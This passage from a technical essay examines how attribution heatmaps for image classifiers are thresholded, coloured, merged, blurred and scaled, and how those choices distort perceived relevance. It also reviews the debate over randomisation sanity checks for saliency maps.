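A pixel with almost no relevance may belong to a region that has a lot in total. In the map of 1,000 pixels, the 900 weakest hold 18% of the total, nearly twice as much as the strongest pixel. Real maps are similar. In the 63 images, the weakest pixels, roughly 850,000 of them, held about 20% of the magnitude, while the fireboat's 500 strongest pixels held 7.7%. Removing pixels below a threshold may therefore delete more relevance than a badly scaled picture shows.

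Some of the relevance that a threshold removes is surely noise, and small positive and negative values may cancel out. But a network could also recognise fog, or the texture of skin, from weak evidence spread over a large area. A developer can distinguish the two cases by adding up the removed signed relevance in each region. If the sum is close to zero, the threshold removed little net evidence there. If it is large, the threshold removed evidence that affected the output, and for a method that satisfies conservation, the sum is the size of that contribution.

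Adding up relevance by region before drawing it avoids much of the problem. Besides their heatmaps, Moreno and colleagues calculate total relevance for the mouth, nose, eyes and other parts of the face, so thousands of weak pixels can add up to a strong region. They discard relevance outside those parts, so the regional sums no longer add up to the network's output. Google Cloud recommends starting without clipping for XRAI, a method that highlights regions, because XRAI's colours are meant to show low relevance as well as high.

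### Closing and opening

Thresholds often leave ragged shapes with holes and stray dots. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues clean these up with two operations, closing and opening, which move a small window across the map. Closing replaces every pixel with the highest value in its window, then replaces every pixel in the result with the lowest value in its window. Opening does these steps in the opposite order.

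The effects are easy to follow in a row of five pixels, with a window that covers a pixel and its direct neighbours:

| Relevance | After closing | After closing, then opening |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 0, 8, 0, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |

The isolated 8 disappears, even though no pixel in the table has more relevance. Three 8s with gaps between them become a solid bar, which raises the total relevance from 24 to 40. Both operations change a pixel based only on the pattern of relevance around it, regardless of whether the network used that pixel.

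In two dimensions, Nain's drawing routine uses a window of 3 by 3 pixels when the user switches the clean-up on. Opening then removes any bright feature that cannot contain a full 3 by 3 block, so a line two pixels wide vanishes regardless of its length or relevance. This puts whiskers, cracks, thin blood vessels and microaneurysms at risk, though it would be harmless for a network that recognises boats by their hulls. Closing is more dangerous when the network relies on a pattern of dots, because it fills the gaps and makes the pattern look like a solid patch.

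### Drawing outlines

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues draw their outlines in four steps:

1. Turn the map into a mask, with 1 for every pixel whose relevance is not zero and 0 for the others.
2. Group the pixels marked 1 into connected components, which are sets of pixels that touch.
3. Add up the relevance in each component and keep the N components with the largest sums.
4. Draw only their borders.

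The first step depends heavily on the lower threshold. Integrated Gradients gives most pixels at least a little relevance, so without a threshold much of the image could merge into one component.

Ranking by summed relevance is a good idea because weak evidence can rank high if it covers many pixels. A patch of 500 pixels with a relevance of 1 each outranks a spot of 20 pixels with 10 each. But this helps only if the weak pixels are above the threshold and touch one another. Fifty separate pixels with a relevance of 8 each have a total of 400, but each is ranked on its own 8.

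For the last step, the paper suggests subtracting the opening of a component from the component. With a small window, this would leave almost nothing of a solid rectangle, since opening doesn't change it. Nain instead uses erosion, which removes one layer of pixels from the component, and keeps the removed layer as a continuous line.

Nain's code differs more seriously in the third step. It converts the map to ones and zeros before adding up each component, so it ranks components by their number of pixels. A patch of 400 pixels at 1% of the scale therefore ranks above a spot of 9 pixels at 90%, although the spot has about twice as much relevance. The code also fills holes before counting, so pixels with no relevance can raise a component's rank.

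By default, Google Cloud draws outlines for Integrated Gradients and shows only positive relevance, so a user has to change two settings to see individual pixels of both signs. Outlines can miss small features. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suspect that their clean-up step deleted some of these features before the program drew the outlines, which would explain why doctors more often found important features missing from the outlined maps. Nain's code keeps at most three components, so an eye with twenty separate microaneurysms would get no more than three outlines.

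## Can colour intensity be proportional to relevance?

Clipping gives the few pixels beyond the scale bound b the same colour. For all other pixels, twice the relevance should still look twice as intense. This depends on how the program converts relevance to colour and how people perceive that colour. A developer can make the conversion exactly proportional with a single setting. Making the perceived intensity proportional is harder, and the usual blue–white–red colour map fails to do so because it makes negative relevance look stronger than positive relevance of the same size.

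### From relevance to screen colour

The transfer function g controls the first link. If u stands for R_p / b, the linear version is g(u) = u. The main alternative is a power law:

g(u) = sign(u) × |u|^γ

The formula raises the magnitude to the power γ and then restores the sign. It is linear when γ = 1, strengthens weak values when γ is below 1, and weakens them further when γ is above 1.

| Relevance as a share of b | Intensity, γ = 1 | Intensity, γ = 0.5 | Intensity, γ = 2 |
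|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the relevance multiplies the intensity by 2^γ, so only γ = 1 doubles it. With γ = 0.5 the factor is 1.41.

A square root (γ = 0.5) is an alternative to clipping for long-tailed maps. In the fireboat image, the square root and clipping at the 99th percentile both raise the pixel that completes 75% of the relevance from 4% intensity to 20%. The square root also keeps even the strongest pixels distinct from one another, but it distorts every comparison in the picture, whereas clipping distorts only those that involve a clipped pixel. Clipping is therefore better for comparing regions. Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization*, a guide for users of the Python plotting library, advises that there should probably be a good reason for using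 a power law.

Matplotlib also offers a scale that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out, for both positive and negative values. On the logarithmic part, going from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the colour as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. This helps when relevance spans several orders of magnitude, but the colours then show ratios rather than amounts.

### From screen colour to what people see

To check the second link, a developer needs a measure of how colours look. CIELAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches the difference people see between them. One of its three coordinates is lightness, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two run from green to red and from blue to yellow, and a colour's distance from grey on these two is its chroma, or vividness. For all but the darkest colours, lightness depends on the luminance Y, the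 amount of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity:

L* = 116 × (Y / Y_white)^(1/3) − 16

On a standard screen, this gives the following values for greys:

| Grey level (0 to 255) | Share of the scale | Light compared with white | L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25% | 5% | 27 |
| 128 | 50% | 22% | 54 |
| 192 | 75% | 53% | 78 |
| 255 | 100% | 100% | 100 |

Mapping relevance linearly to grey levels, from black to white, gives an almost proportional picture. Screens turn grey levels into light along a steep curve, but the cube root in the formula for L*, a measure of perceived lightness, nearly cancels that curve. From level 64 to level 128 on a 255-level scale, the light increases fourfold but L* only doubles. L* is slightly too low near black, where level 10 is 4% of the way up the scale but has an L* of about 3 out of 100.

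Kovesi (2015), in *Good Colour Maps*, points out that most people use uncalibrated displays in uncontrolled lighting. He suggests limiting a colour map's lightness (L*) to between about 10 and 95, because monitors and printers often lose differences at both ends of the scale.

Colour maps in general are usually expected to be perceptually uniform, meaning that equal steps in the data look equally large anywhere on the scale. *Exploiting Colorimetry for Fidelity in Data Visualization* (2020) defines this as a constant "perceptual derivative", the rate at which the visible colour changes with the data value. A simple way to make a uniform map is to draw a straight line between two colours in a uniform colour space and take evenly spaced points along it.

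Proportionality requires each colour's difference from the colour of zero to be proportional to relevance, while uniformity only requires equal steps in relevance to produce equal steps in colour. A uniform colour map is also proportional if its colours lie on a straight line in colour space that starts at the colour of zero. If the path bends, for example from dark blue through green to yellow, the direct distance between two colours is shorter than the path between them, so equal steps no longer add up to a proportional difference. Lightness can still be proportional to relevance on such a path if it rises by the same amount at every step.

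### Why lightness matters most

Kovesi argues that lightness matters far more than hue or chroma for seeing fine structure. The standard colour-difference formulas come from experiments in which people compared large, isolated patches that filled 2 or 10 degrees of the visual field. An object 10 millimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres, fills only about 1 degree. People see patterns made of hue alone less well above about 3 cycles per degree and stop seeing them at about 11 or 12, but they can still see patterns of light and dark at finer scales.

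Heatmaps can easily exceed that limit. A map of 224 by 224 pixels, printed 6 centimetres wide and viewed from 60 centimetres, has about 39 pixels per degree, so alternating red and blue pixels form a pattern of nearly 20 cycles per degree. The two hues then blend, as they probably did in the purple areas that *Relative Attributing Propagation* criticises. Enlarging the same map to 24 centimetres reduces the pattern to about 5 cycles per degree.

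Kovesi tests colour maps with an image of a sine wave on top of a steady ramp. The wave's height is 10% of the data range, and the wave should be equally visible from one side to the other. Several colour maps from commercial software hide it completely in places. A map with a constant lightness (L*) of 70, which varies only in hue and chroma, makes the wave almost impossible to see anywhere.

Kovesi also gives a procedure for repairing an uneven colour map:

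1. Calculate the difference in L* between each colour in the map and the next.
2. Add up the sizes of these differences along the map to get a running total.
3. Divide the total into equal steps, and take the colour found at each step as the next entry of the new map.
4. Repeat the procedure on the result to remove small errors from interpolation.

The procedure squeezes long stretches with almost no change in lightness into a few entries, which makes the hue jump.

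### Red and blue of equal strength

In a blue–white–red map, equal amounts of positive and negative relevance should differ equally from white. Pure screen red has an L* of 53 and pure screen blue 32, according to Kovesi. Red is thus 47 points darker than white, and blue is 68 points darker. Blue also has more chroma, 134 against 105, which makes the imbalance worse. If the map mixes each colour with white in linear proportion, as Zennit's default does, the differences from white are as follows:

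| Magnitude as a share of b | Red: L* below white | Blue: L* below white |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 9 | 10 |
| 25% | 17 | 21 |
| 50% | 32 | 41 |
| 100% | 47 | 68 |

Neither column is proportional to relevance. Doubling the relevance from 50% to 100% of the scale makes red only about 1.5 times as dark relative to white, and blue about 1.7 times. The imbalance between the signs grows with magnitude, from 22% at a quarter of the scale to 45% at full scale. With b = 8, a pixel with a relevance of −4.6 is as dark as one with +8.

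This distorts the balance of evidence in the four-pixel map of +8, +2, −1 and −4, where the positive total is twice the negative one. With symmetric normalisation and b = 8, the red pixels are 47 and 17 points darker than white, and the blue pixels 10 and 41. Red adds up to 64 and blue to 51, a ratio of 1.25. Full colour distances in CIELAB, which include hue and chroma, give a ratio of about 1.4. The program calculated the intensity percentages correctly, so the whole error arises between the screen and the viewer.

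Under Kovesi's rule for diverging maps, both ends need the same chroma and, if the middle is the lightest or darkest point, the same lightness. Matplotlib similarly advises about equal minimum lightness (L*) at both ends and recommends its built-in maps RdBu (red to blue) and BrBG (brown to blue-green). Its coolwarm map also meets this guideline but covers a narrower range of lightness, so weak relevance will be harder to see. RdBu puts red at the low end, so showing positive relevance in red requires the reversed version, RdBu_r.

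Zennit's other signed maps don't solve the problem. The "france" map uses a softer blue and red, but the blue end still has an L* of about 36 and the red end about 54. The "coleus" map runs from green through light grey to magenta. Its magenta end is about 34 points darker than the grey, but its green end is only about 11 points darker, so negative relevance would look weak, the reverse of the fault in blue–white–red.

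Kovesi's repair procedure works here only if the developer first matches the lightness of the two ends. On a blue–white–red map, the blue half accounts for 59% of the total change in lightness. Making the lightness steps equal across the whole map would therefore move white from the middle to 59% of the way along, so zero would no longer be white.

### Keeping zero neutral

Zero can also lose its neutral colour through scaling. Zennit's guide shows this with an artificial pattern of fading ripples whose values run from −0.5 to 1.0. If the program stretches the colours from the minimum to the maximum, the position of zero on the colour map is:

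(0 − (−0.5)) / (1.0 − (−0.5)) = 1/3

White is at 1/2 on the colour scale, so it marks the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, which is +0.25. Zero therefore falls on the blue side, a third of the way from white to full blue, where L* is about 73 instead of 100. Every pixel between 0 and +0.25 looks like negative evidence even though it is positive.

Because so many attribution values are close to zero, a tint that affects only zero and its neighbours can cover most of the picture.

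Symmetric normalisation corrects this by taking b as the largest magnitude and using the position:

(R_p + b) / (2b)

Zero is then always at 1/2. In the ripple example b is 1.0, so +1.0 becomes full red and −0.5 becomes half-strength blue. The stronger half of the blue range is unused, which is correct because the map has no values below −0.5. If the strongest negative value were only 1% as strong as the strongest positive one, the viewer would see no blue. Stretching the blue side would make the negative evidence visible, but it would also make it look a hundred times stronger than it is.

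Matplotlib offers both options. CenteredNorm keeps a chosen value, such as zero, in the middle of the colour map and sends the largest deviation from it to one end. TwoSlopeNorm also fixes the middle but scales the two sides differently. With the ripples, it could keep zero white and still draw −0.5 as strongly as +1.0. A fair comparison of the signs therefore needs the same scale on both sides as well as a white zero.

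Sequential colour maps also need to start at zero if colour intensity is to be proportional to relevance. VisionHeatmaps.jl strongly recommends using minimum-to-maximum scaling only with sequential colours, and zero-centred scaling only with diverging ones. This is good advice for signed values, but minimum-to-maximum scaling can still mislead when all values are positive. If magnitudes run from 5 to 10, 5 gets the weakest colour and 7.5 looks half as strong as 10. Zennit's guide suggests setting the lower limit to zero for unsigned values, which restores the proportions. With symmetric normalisation, however, the same setting gives every negative value the colour of zero, which hides the negative evidence.

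### The trouble with a white centre

Even in a well-matched diverging map, lightness rises towards white at zero and then suddenly falls. Kovesi shows that viewers see this turning point as a line or edge that isn't in the data. Blurring the map's list of colours slightly around its centre removes the false edge without changing the relevance values. He finds that a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 entries is usually enough for a map with 256 entries.

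The drawback of smoothing is a small flat area around zero where the lightness barely changes. Each side of the colour map has 128 entries, so one standard deviation covers about 4% to 5.5% of the scale. In a long-tailed heatmap, many relevant pixels lie within that range. Smoothing would make them even harder to see, so it seems better to tolerate the false edge or to lower b first.

With or without smoothing, pale red and pale blue pixels have nearly the same lightness, so fine structures that cross zero are hard to see. Attribution maps contain many such structures because positive and negative values often lie side by side along an edge.

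One alternative to a red–white–blue map such as RdBu is a map that runs from blue through grey to yellow and gets steadily lighter. Kovesi compared the two kinds of map on gravity measurements from West Africa and found features near zero easier to interpret in blue–grey–yellow. Its two signs also remain distinct in a black-and-white print. But positive and negative values share one range of lightness, so each has about half the range it would have in a map with a white centre and dark ends. Strong negative relevance also looks dark and strong positive relevance looks light, so a viewer may take the light areas for the important ones. For an attribution map in which the two signs matter equally, RdBu is probably easier to understand, and blue–grey–yellow is more useful as a second view of details near zero.

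### Rainbow maps

Rainbow maps such as jet fail almost every requirement. They run from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red, and their lightness rises and falls repeatedly. Kovesi finds false boundaries at cyan, yellow and red, where the lightness changes abruptly, and a wide green band in which real differences almost disappear. *CMasher* (2020), which introduces a collection of uniform colour maps, attributes the green band to people noticing small variations in red and blue more easily than in green.

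Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, measured the distortion by adding up the visible colour differences along each colour map and comparing the running total with a straight line. For jet, the gap can exceed 7% of the displayed data range. On a relevance scale from −8 to +8, that is an error of more than 1.1, which is larger than the magnitude of the pixel with −1.

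Signed attributions make this worse. The early heatmap by Bach and colleagues puts zero in the green part of the jet colour map, where differences are hardest to see, so weak evidence for and against the class is hard to tell apart. Yellow, partway up the positive side, has a lightness (L*) of about 97, compared with 53 for pure red. Crameri and colleagues note that yellow attracts the eye most, so a moderately relevant pixel can stand out more than the most relevant one.

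Rainbow maps are also hard to read for people with colour-vision deficiency, which affects an estimated 8% of men and 0.5% of women worldwide. Crameri and colleagues advise against any map that combines red and green of similar lightness. Captum's signed display uses red and green, so someone who can't tell them apart may see how strong the evidence is but not whether it is positive or negative.

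Kovesi mentions earlier research which found that rainbow maps work well for looking up values with a colour key. He also constructs a less harmful version that leaves out cyan and evens out the lightness, but it still has small flat spots at yellow and red, and its colours still have no obvious order.

Crameri and colleagues attribute the survival of rainbow maps to their eye-catching looks, years of use as the default in common software, and the habits of senior scientists. Many people never deliberately choose their colours, and reviewers who ask for a change often meet resistance. Custom within a field also matters. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) acknowledge the controversy over rainbow maps but use one because it is the current norm for saliency maps. They study how models that accept both images and text answer questions about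 charts. For every word of the question, they multiply the model's attention to each part of the chart by the positive part of its gradient, add up the results, and draw them over the chart, with dark blue for unimportant areas and red for important ones.

The values in Dong and Crisan's heatmaps are never negative, so a perceptually uniform sequential colour map would have suited them. They interpret a faint blue tint along the tops of some bars as a sign that those areas were slightly important to three of the four models they compared, but on a rainbow scale, viewers can't judge from the tint how slight that importance is.

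Viridis, which comes with Matplotlib, is a good replacement and is uniform for people with normal colour vision. *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency to enable accurate interpretation of scientific data* (Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow, 2018) derives cividis from it by simulating how viridis looks to people with colour-vision deficiency, making the steps between neighbouring colours as even as possible, and widening the range of lightness. Cividis runs from blue to yellow and looks almost the same to people with and without red–green deficiency. VisionHeatmaps.jl uses another uniform map, Crameri's batlow, by default, although its guide also shows how to recreate the familiar Grad-CAM look with jet. Viridis, cividis and batlow are sequential and suit Grad-CAM or magnitudes, but they have no neutral middle colour for signed relevance.

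### Can a score that takes account of the data find these faults?

Because a colour map's performance depends on the data, *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* scores the coloured picture rather than the colour map alone. At every point x it calculates:

T(x) = (speed of the colour map at that value) × (steepness of the data at x)

The speed is the visible colour change per unit of data. T is high where neighbouring points have clearly different colours. The average of T over the picture measures how well viewers can distinguish neighbouring values, and its variance measures how evenly the visible differences are spread. A third score measures how abruptly the colour response changes from place to place.

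The researchers tested eight colour maps on nine datasets, including ocean temperatures and artificial noise. On data that increases steadily from one side to the other, the maps' rankings closely matched those of older methods that ignore the data. On noise with a skewed distribution, the rankings changed, and a diverging map called spectral fell well below its usual second place. In a test field with positive and negative regions separated by a line of zeros, the coolwarm map concentrated its visible differences around zero, while spectral spread them over several bands.

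None of the nine datasets was an attribution map, but the calculation would work on one. The framework assumes a linear transfer function by default and can include a curved one as an extra step. It can also score selected regions, so a developer could compare positive and negative pixels and might find that blue changes faster than red.

However, the score has serious gaps as a test of proportionality. It compares neighbours only with each other, not with zero. Adding 3 to every relevance value and drawing the result with a perfectly uniform colour map would leave T the same everywhere, although every pixel with zero relevance would now be coloured. The score also measures the size of a colour change but not its direction, so it cannot show whether the colours are in a sensible order.

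Long tails cause a different problem because, on a linear scale, a few extreme pixels differ enormously from their neighbours and can dominate both the average and the variance. Noise also raises the average. When the researchers simulated an earlier experiment in which people estimated values from coloured maps, finer patterns raised the score, although they had increased people's errors in the original experiment. The ranking of colour maps still broadly matched the human results, so the score seems useful for comparing colour maps on the same attributions. It is unsuitable for comparing attribution methods, since a noisy method could score highest. Measuring D, the visible difference from zero's colour, at a few relevance values is a simpler and more direct test of proportionality.

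The paper also uses T to adjust colour maps automatically, giving more of the colour range to values whose differences are hard to see. This could reveal weak structure in a long-tailed map, but it amounts to applying a curved transfer function, so colour intensity is no longer proportional to relevance. On a signed map, the adjustment could also move the neutral colour away from zero, unless the developer adjusts the positive and negative sides equally and keeps the midpoint fixed.

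## Can a viewer recover each pixel's true value?

A colour scale can show only the values that a program passes to it. Before applying the scale, the program usually divides each image's values by a different number, and it often merges three colour channels, enlarges a coarse grid or blurs the map. It may then blend the colours with a photograph. A viewer who knows the settings can reverse some of these steps in principle, but others permanently discard the original values.

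### Merging the colour channels

Suppose the red, green and blue channels of a pixel have relevance +3, −2 and −1. VisionHeatmaps.jl can reduce them to one number by adding them up, taking their norm or taking the largest magnitude. The table compares this pixel with two others:

| Relevance of red, green, blue | Sum | Norm | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −2, −1 | 0 | 3.74 | 3 |
| +2, +2, +2 | +6 | 3.46 | 2 |
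| −2, −2, −2 | −6 | 3.46 | 2 |

Only the sum preserves conservation. It gives the first pixel 0, which is correct as a net contribution but hides that every channel mattered. The norm and the largest magnitude show that the channels mattered, but they lose the sign and rank the first pixel above the second, even though the second contributed 6 to the output and the first made no net contribution.

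The masking functions in TruLens can average the channels instead. Averaging gives the same pattern as summing, but each value is a third of the pixel's contribution, so the total no longer matches the output.

A viewer cannot reverse any of these reductions. A sum of 0 might come from three zeros or from three large values that cancel. Drawing one map per channel would keep every value but triple the number of pictures. For signed evidence, the sum seems the best default because it at least has a clear meaning.

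### 49 values in 50,176 pixels

If a network's last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, Grad-CAM computes 49 values. Enlarging the grid to 224 by 224 produces 50,176 pixels but still only 49 independent values. Each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

If the program copies each value across its block, the viewer can see how coarse the map is, but smooth interpolation hides this. Halfway between a cell with 8 and a cell with 0, the picture shows 4, which Grad-CAM never computed. Interpolation also determines the exact position of a coloured patch's edge, even when the edge seems to follow the outline of a dog. A cell's value also reflects more than its own block, because a neuron that deep in the network usually responds to a much larger part of the image.

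Enlarging the heatmap by copying each of its 49 values across a block of pixels also multiplies their total by 1,024, so anyone who adds up relevance by region should use the original grid.

One popular fix, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, so all detail finer than the grid comes from guided backpropagation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe this method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and report that maps from guided backpropagation did not change even when the network's weights were random. The added detail therefore probably reflects the photograph more than the network. Leaving the blocks visible looks worse but gives viewers a more accurate idea of the map's resolution.

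### Blurring

The TruLens function that overlays a heatmap on a photograph blurs the map with a radius of 10 by default. If the radius is the standard deviation of the Gaussian, the value at an isolated pixel with a relevance of 8 falls to about 0.013, and the rest spreads to the surrounding pixels. If the program then scales the map to its maximum, the viewer sees a wide patch with a full-strength centre where only one pixel had any relevance. Blurring also makes neighbouring values of opposite sign partly cancel.

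Taking absolute values first avoids the cancellation but loses the sign. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) prepares its maps of brain scans in this way:

1. Take the absolute value of every attribution.
2. Smooth the map with a Gaussian that is 4 millimetres wide at half its height.
3. Divide the map by its own 99th percentile.
4. Remove everything below a threshold, by default the 99th percentile for brain images and the 95th for ordinary photographs.

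In a brain image, only the top 1% of values remain, and all of them are at least 1, so a colour scale that ends at 1 would show them in a single colour. This is acceptable for the paper's purpose, which was to check whether the maps located a known signal. For this test, the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. The maps would be a poor guide to how much a brain region contributed, or in which direction.

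### Laying the map over the photograph

With I_p for the photograph's colour and α for the opacity, the formula for an overlay is:

displayed colour = α × C(g(R_p / b)) + (1 − α) × I_p

The displayed colour therefore depends on the photograph as well as the relevance. The next table gives the red, green and blue screen values, on a scale of 0 to 255, for a white-to-red heatmap at an opacity of 0.5.

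| Pixel in the photograph | Zero relevance (white) | Full relevance (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 0, 0 |
| Mid-grey | 192, 192, 192 | 192, 64, 64 |
| White | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 128, 128 |
| Pure red | 255, 128, 128 | 255, 0, 0 |

Full relevance looks dark red on a black pixel and pink on a white one. Worse, a white wall with full relevance has the same colour as a red fire engine with no relevance.

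Captum avoids this confusion by converting the photograph to grey before it adds the heatmap. In the first three rows, the red value exceeds the green by about 128 at full relevance and by 0 at zero relevance, however light or dark the photograph is, so the tint still depends only on relevance. But the lightness, which people need to see fine structure, depends on both relevance and the photograph. An opacity of 0.5 also halves every difference in screen colour due to relevance, compared with the plain heatmap.

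A computer could recover the heatmap from an overlay by subtracting the photograph's share and dividing by α, but nobody can do this by eye. Captum also has a mode that makes each pixel of the photograph more opaque the stronger its relevance. On a white page, a white pixel looks the same at any opacity, so a viewer cannot see how relevant it is. The mode also cannot show positive and negative relevance together.

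Drawing the heatmap beside the photograph keeps the heatmap's colours intact, but Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues object that viewers then lose track of which points in the two pictures correspond. This hardly matters for a dog that fills half of the picture, but a viewer trying to locate a microaneurysm a few pixels wide may well pick the wrong spot. Drawing both pictures at the same size and marking the same position in each helps.

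### Every image on its own scale

When a program scales each map to its own maximum, a map with a maximum of 8 and one with a maximum of 0.08 look equally strong.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that shows where an image contains a concept such as stripes, tested the effect of this choice. It normally sets the limits of its scale once per concept, using images with the concept and random images without it. When the researchers instead scaled each map from its own lowest to its own highest value, maps of images with the concept still scored reasonably well, but maps of images without it showed much more activation, because the scaling stretched negligible values over the whole range.

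Separate scales also make heatmaps hard to compare over time. In GitHub's *introduce max_val parameter in image plot*, a programmer asks for a fixed maximum in the image plots of SHAP, another attribution library. The programmer was explaining the same image at several points during training to show how a network forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. The plots made no visual sense as a sequence because the same colour stood for a different value in each one.

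With a shared bound of b = 8, the map with a maximum of 0.08 would reach only 1% of the scale. VisionHeatmaps.jl can calculate a common scale for a batch of images, but each heatmap then depends on the others in the batch. Adding an image with a maximum of 80 would dim the map with a maximum of 8 to a tenth of its intensity. A developer who expects to add images later should therefore fix b in advance.

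A shared bound makes sense only if the numbers share a unit. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) combines many maps into aggregate pictures and uses one normalising factor per method. Viewers can therefore compare pictures from the same method, but not the absolute strength of attributions from different methods.

The same difficulty arises when comparing relevance between two networks. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every class score, and with it the relevance from Integrated Gradients or LRP, but the predicted label stays the same. Dividing each pixel's relevance by the net sum over all pixels gives shares of the output, which are easier to compare but become unstable when the net sum is close to zero.

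### Do maps of random networks look unchanged?

In 2018, researchers argued over whether some attribution methods explain the network at all, and the argument turned largely on absolute values and scaling. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produced explanations much like those of trained networks. A map that doesn't depend on the weights cannot help anyone debug the network. Their test had four steps:

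1. Compute a map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and by Spearman rank correlation. This is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, examined the claim for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits and blamed the analysis. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives them zero relevance regardless of the network. Taking absolute values puts these shared zeros at the bottom of both rankings, which raises the correlation. In a simulation with random positive numbers, the correlation exceeded 0.8 when only half of the positions were zero in both lists.

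| How to compare the trained and random networks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, without black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the factor x_p − x′_p in the formula for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the brightness by random numbers and found an average correlation of 0.42 between the results, so even random gradients would leave some similarity.

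Like the correlations, the pictures did not distinguish positive from negative relevance. When Sundararajan and Taly separated the signs, parts of a handwritten 8 changed from positive to negative as the weights became random. They admitted that scaling each of their own pictures to the range 0 to 255 still "destroys the magnitude information", so they printed the sum of the relevance below each map. This sum approached zero as the randomisation continued.

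Adebayo and colleagues answered these concerns in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which showed maps both with and without absolute values. For Integrated Gradients on a photograph of a junco, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, as Sundararajan and Taly had found. Yet the bird's shape remained visible after several more steps of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. The signs of the attributions changed, but the digits were still easy to see, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for sensible explanations.

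The two groups therefore agreed on the numbers for Integrated Gradients. Absolute values caused most of the measured similarity, but restoring the signs doesn't remove the object's outline, because the image is part of the formula. The display also doesn't explain why Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change in any of the networks, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change.

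Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to between −1 and 1. They acknowledged that this hides the sum of the attributions, but argued that it wouldn't affect how people perceive the maps. That seems doubtful, because if all the maps had shared one scale, those of the random networks might have faded, and viewers would have noticed the change.

### Scaling for the eye and scaling for comparison

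Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agreed that the test should use signed values, but raised deeper problems with using it to rank methods. The first is that a map of random numbers scores very well, because it has no correlation with anything and so looks perfectly sensitive to the weights. Sundararajan and Taly had taken a correlation of zero as evidence in favor of Integrated Gradients, but it could partly reflect noisy gradients.

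The second is that the maps should stay somewhat similar. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and features that were strongly active in the lower layers usually still dominate the output. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer barely changed the explanations because skip connections carried most of the signal past it. The class scores before and after were also clearly correlated, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much.

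Binder and colleagues also objected to dividing maps by their largest magnitude before measuring how far apart they are. The maximum depends on a single pixel and varies a great deal. They divided by the root mean square instead:

R_p / √(mean of R²)

Suppose one pixel in a map of 10,000 has a relevance of 10 and all the others have 1. If the outlier rises to 20, dividing by the maximum halves the other pixels' normalized values, from 0.1 to 0.05, while dividing by the root mean square lowers them by only about 1.5%. The root mean square measures distance from zero, which means that a pixel made no contribution, whereas the more familiar standard deviation measures distance from the map's average, which has no particular meaning here.

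But the root mean square is a poor choice for a picture without clipping, because the outlier ends up at about 20 while ordinary pixels are near 1. Binder and colleagues therefore call normalisation for human vision and normalisation for comparing distances "non-equivalent goals". Both discard the total amount of relevance, so two maps with the same pattern but maxima of 8 and 0.08 become identical.

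*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on images built with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), one that reduces the effect of noise by sampling and another that avoids similarity measures.

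Papers from 2026 still differ on whether to keep the signs of attributions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses signed rank correlation and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. *Playing the network backward* (2026) takes absolute values because the original and randomised attributions may follow different sign conventions. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Dropping the sign can matter a good deal, since *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that absolute and signed versions of the same attributions highlight notably different regions.

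Even without negative values, two measures can give conflicting results about whether a map has changed. For one kind of map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the versions from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But their strongest 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

A viewer's impression of whether two explanations agree can depend entirely on the colour scale. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their values are in reverse order. They look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 12, but like opposites on a scale from 10 to 12.

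### Legends, labels and stored values

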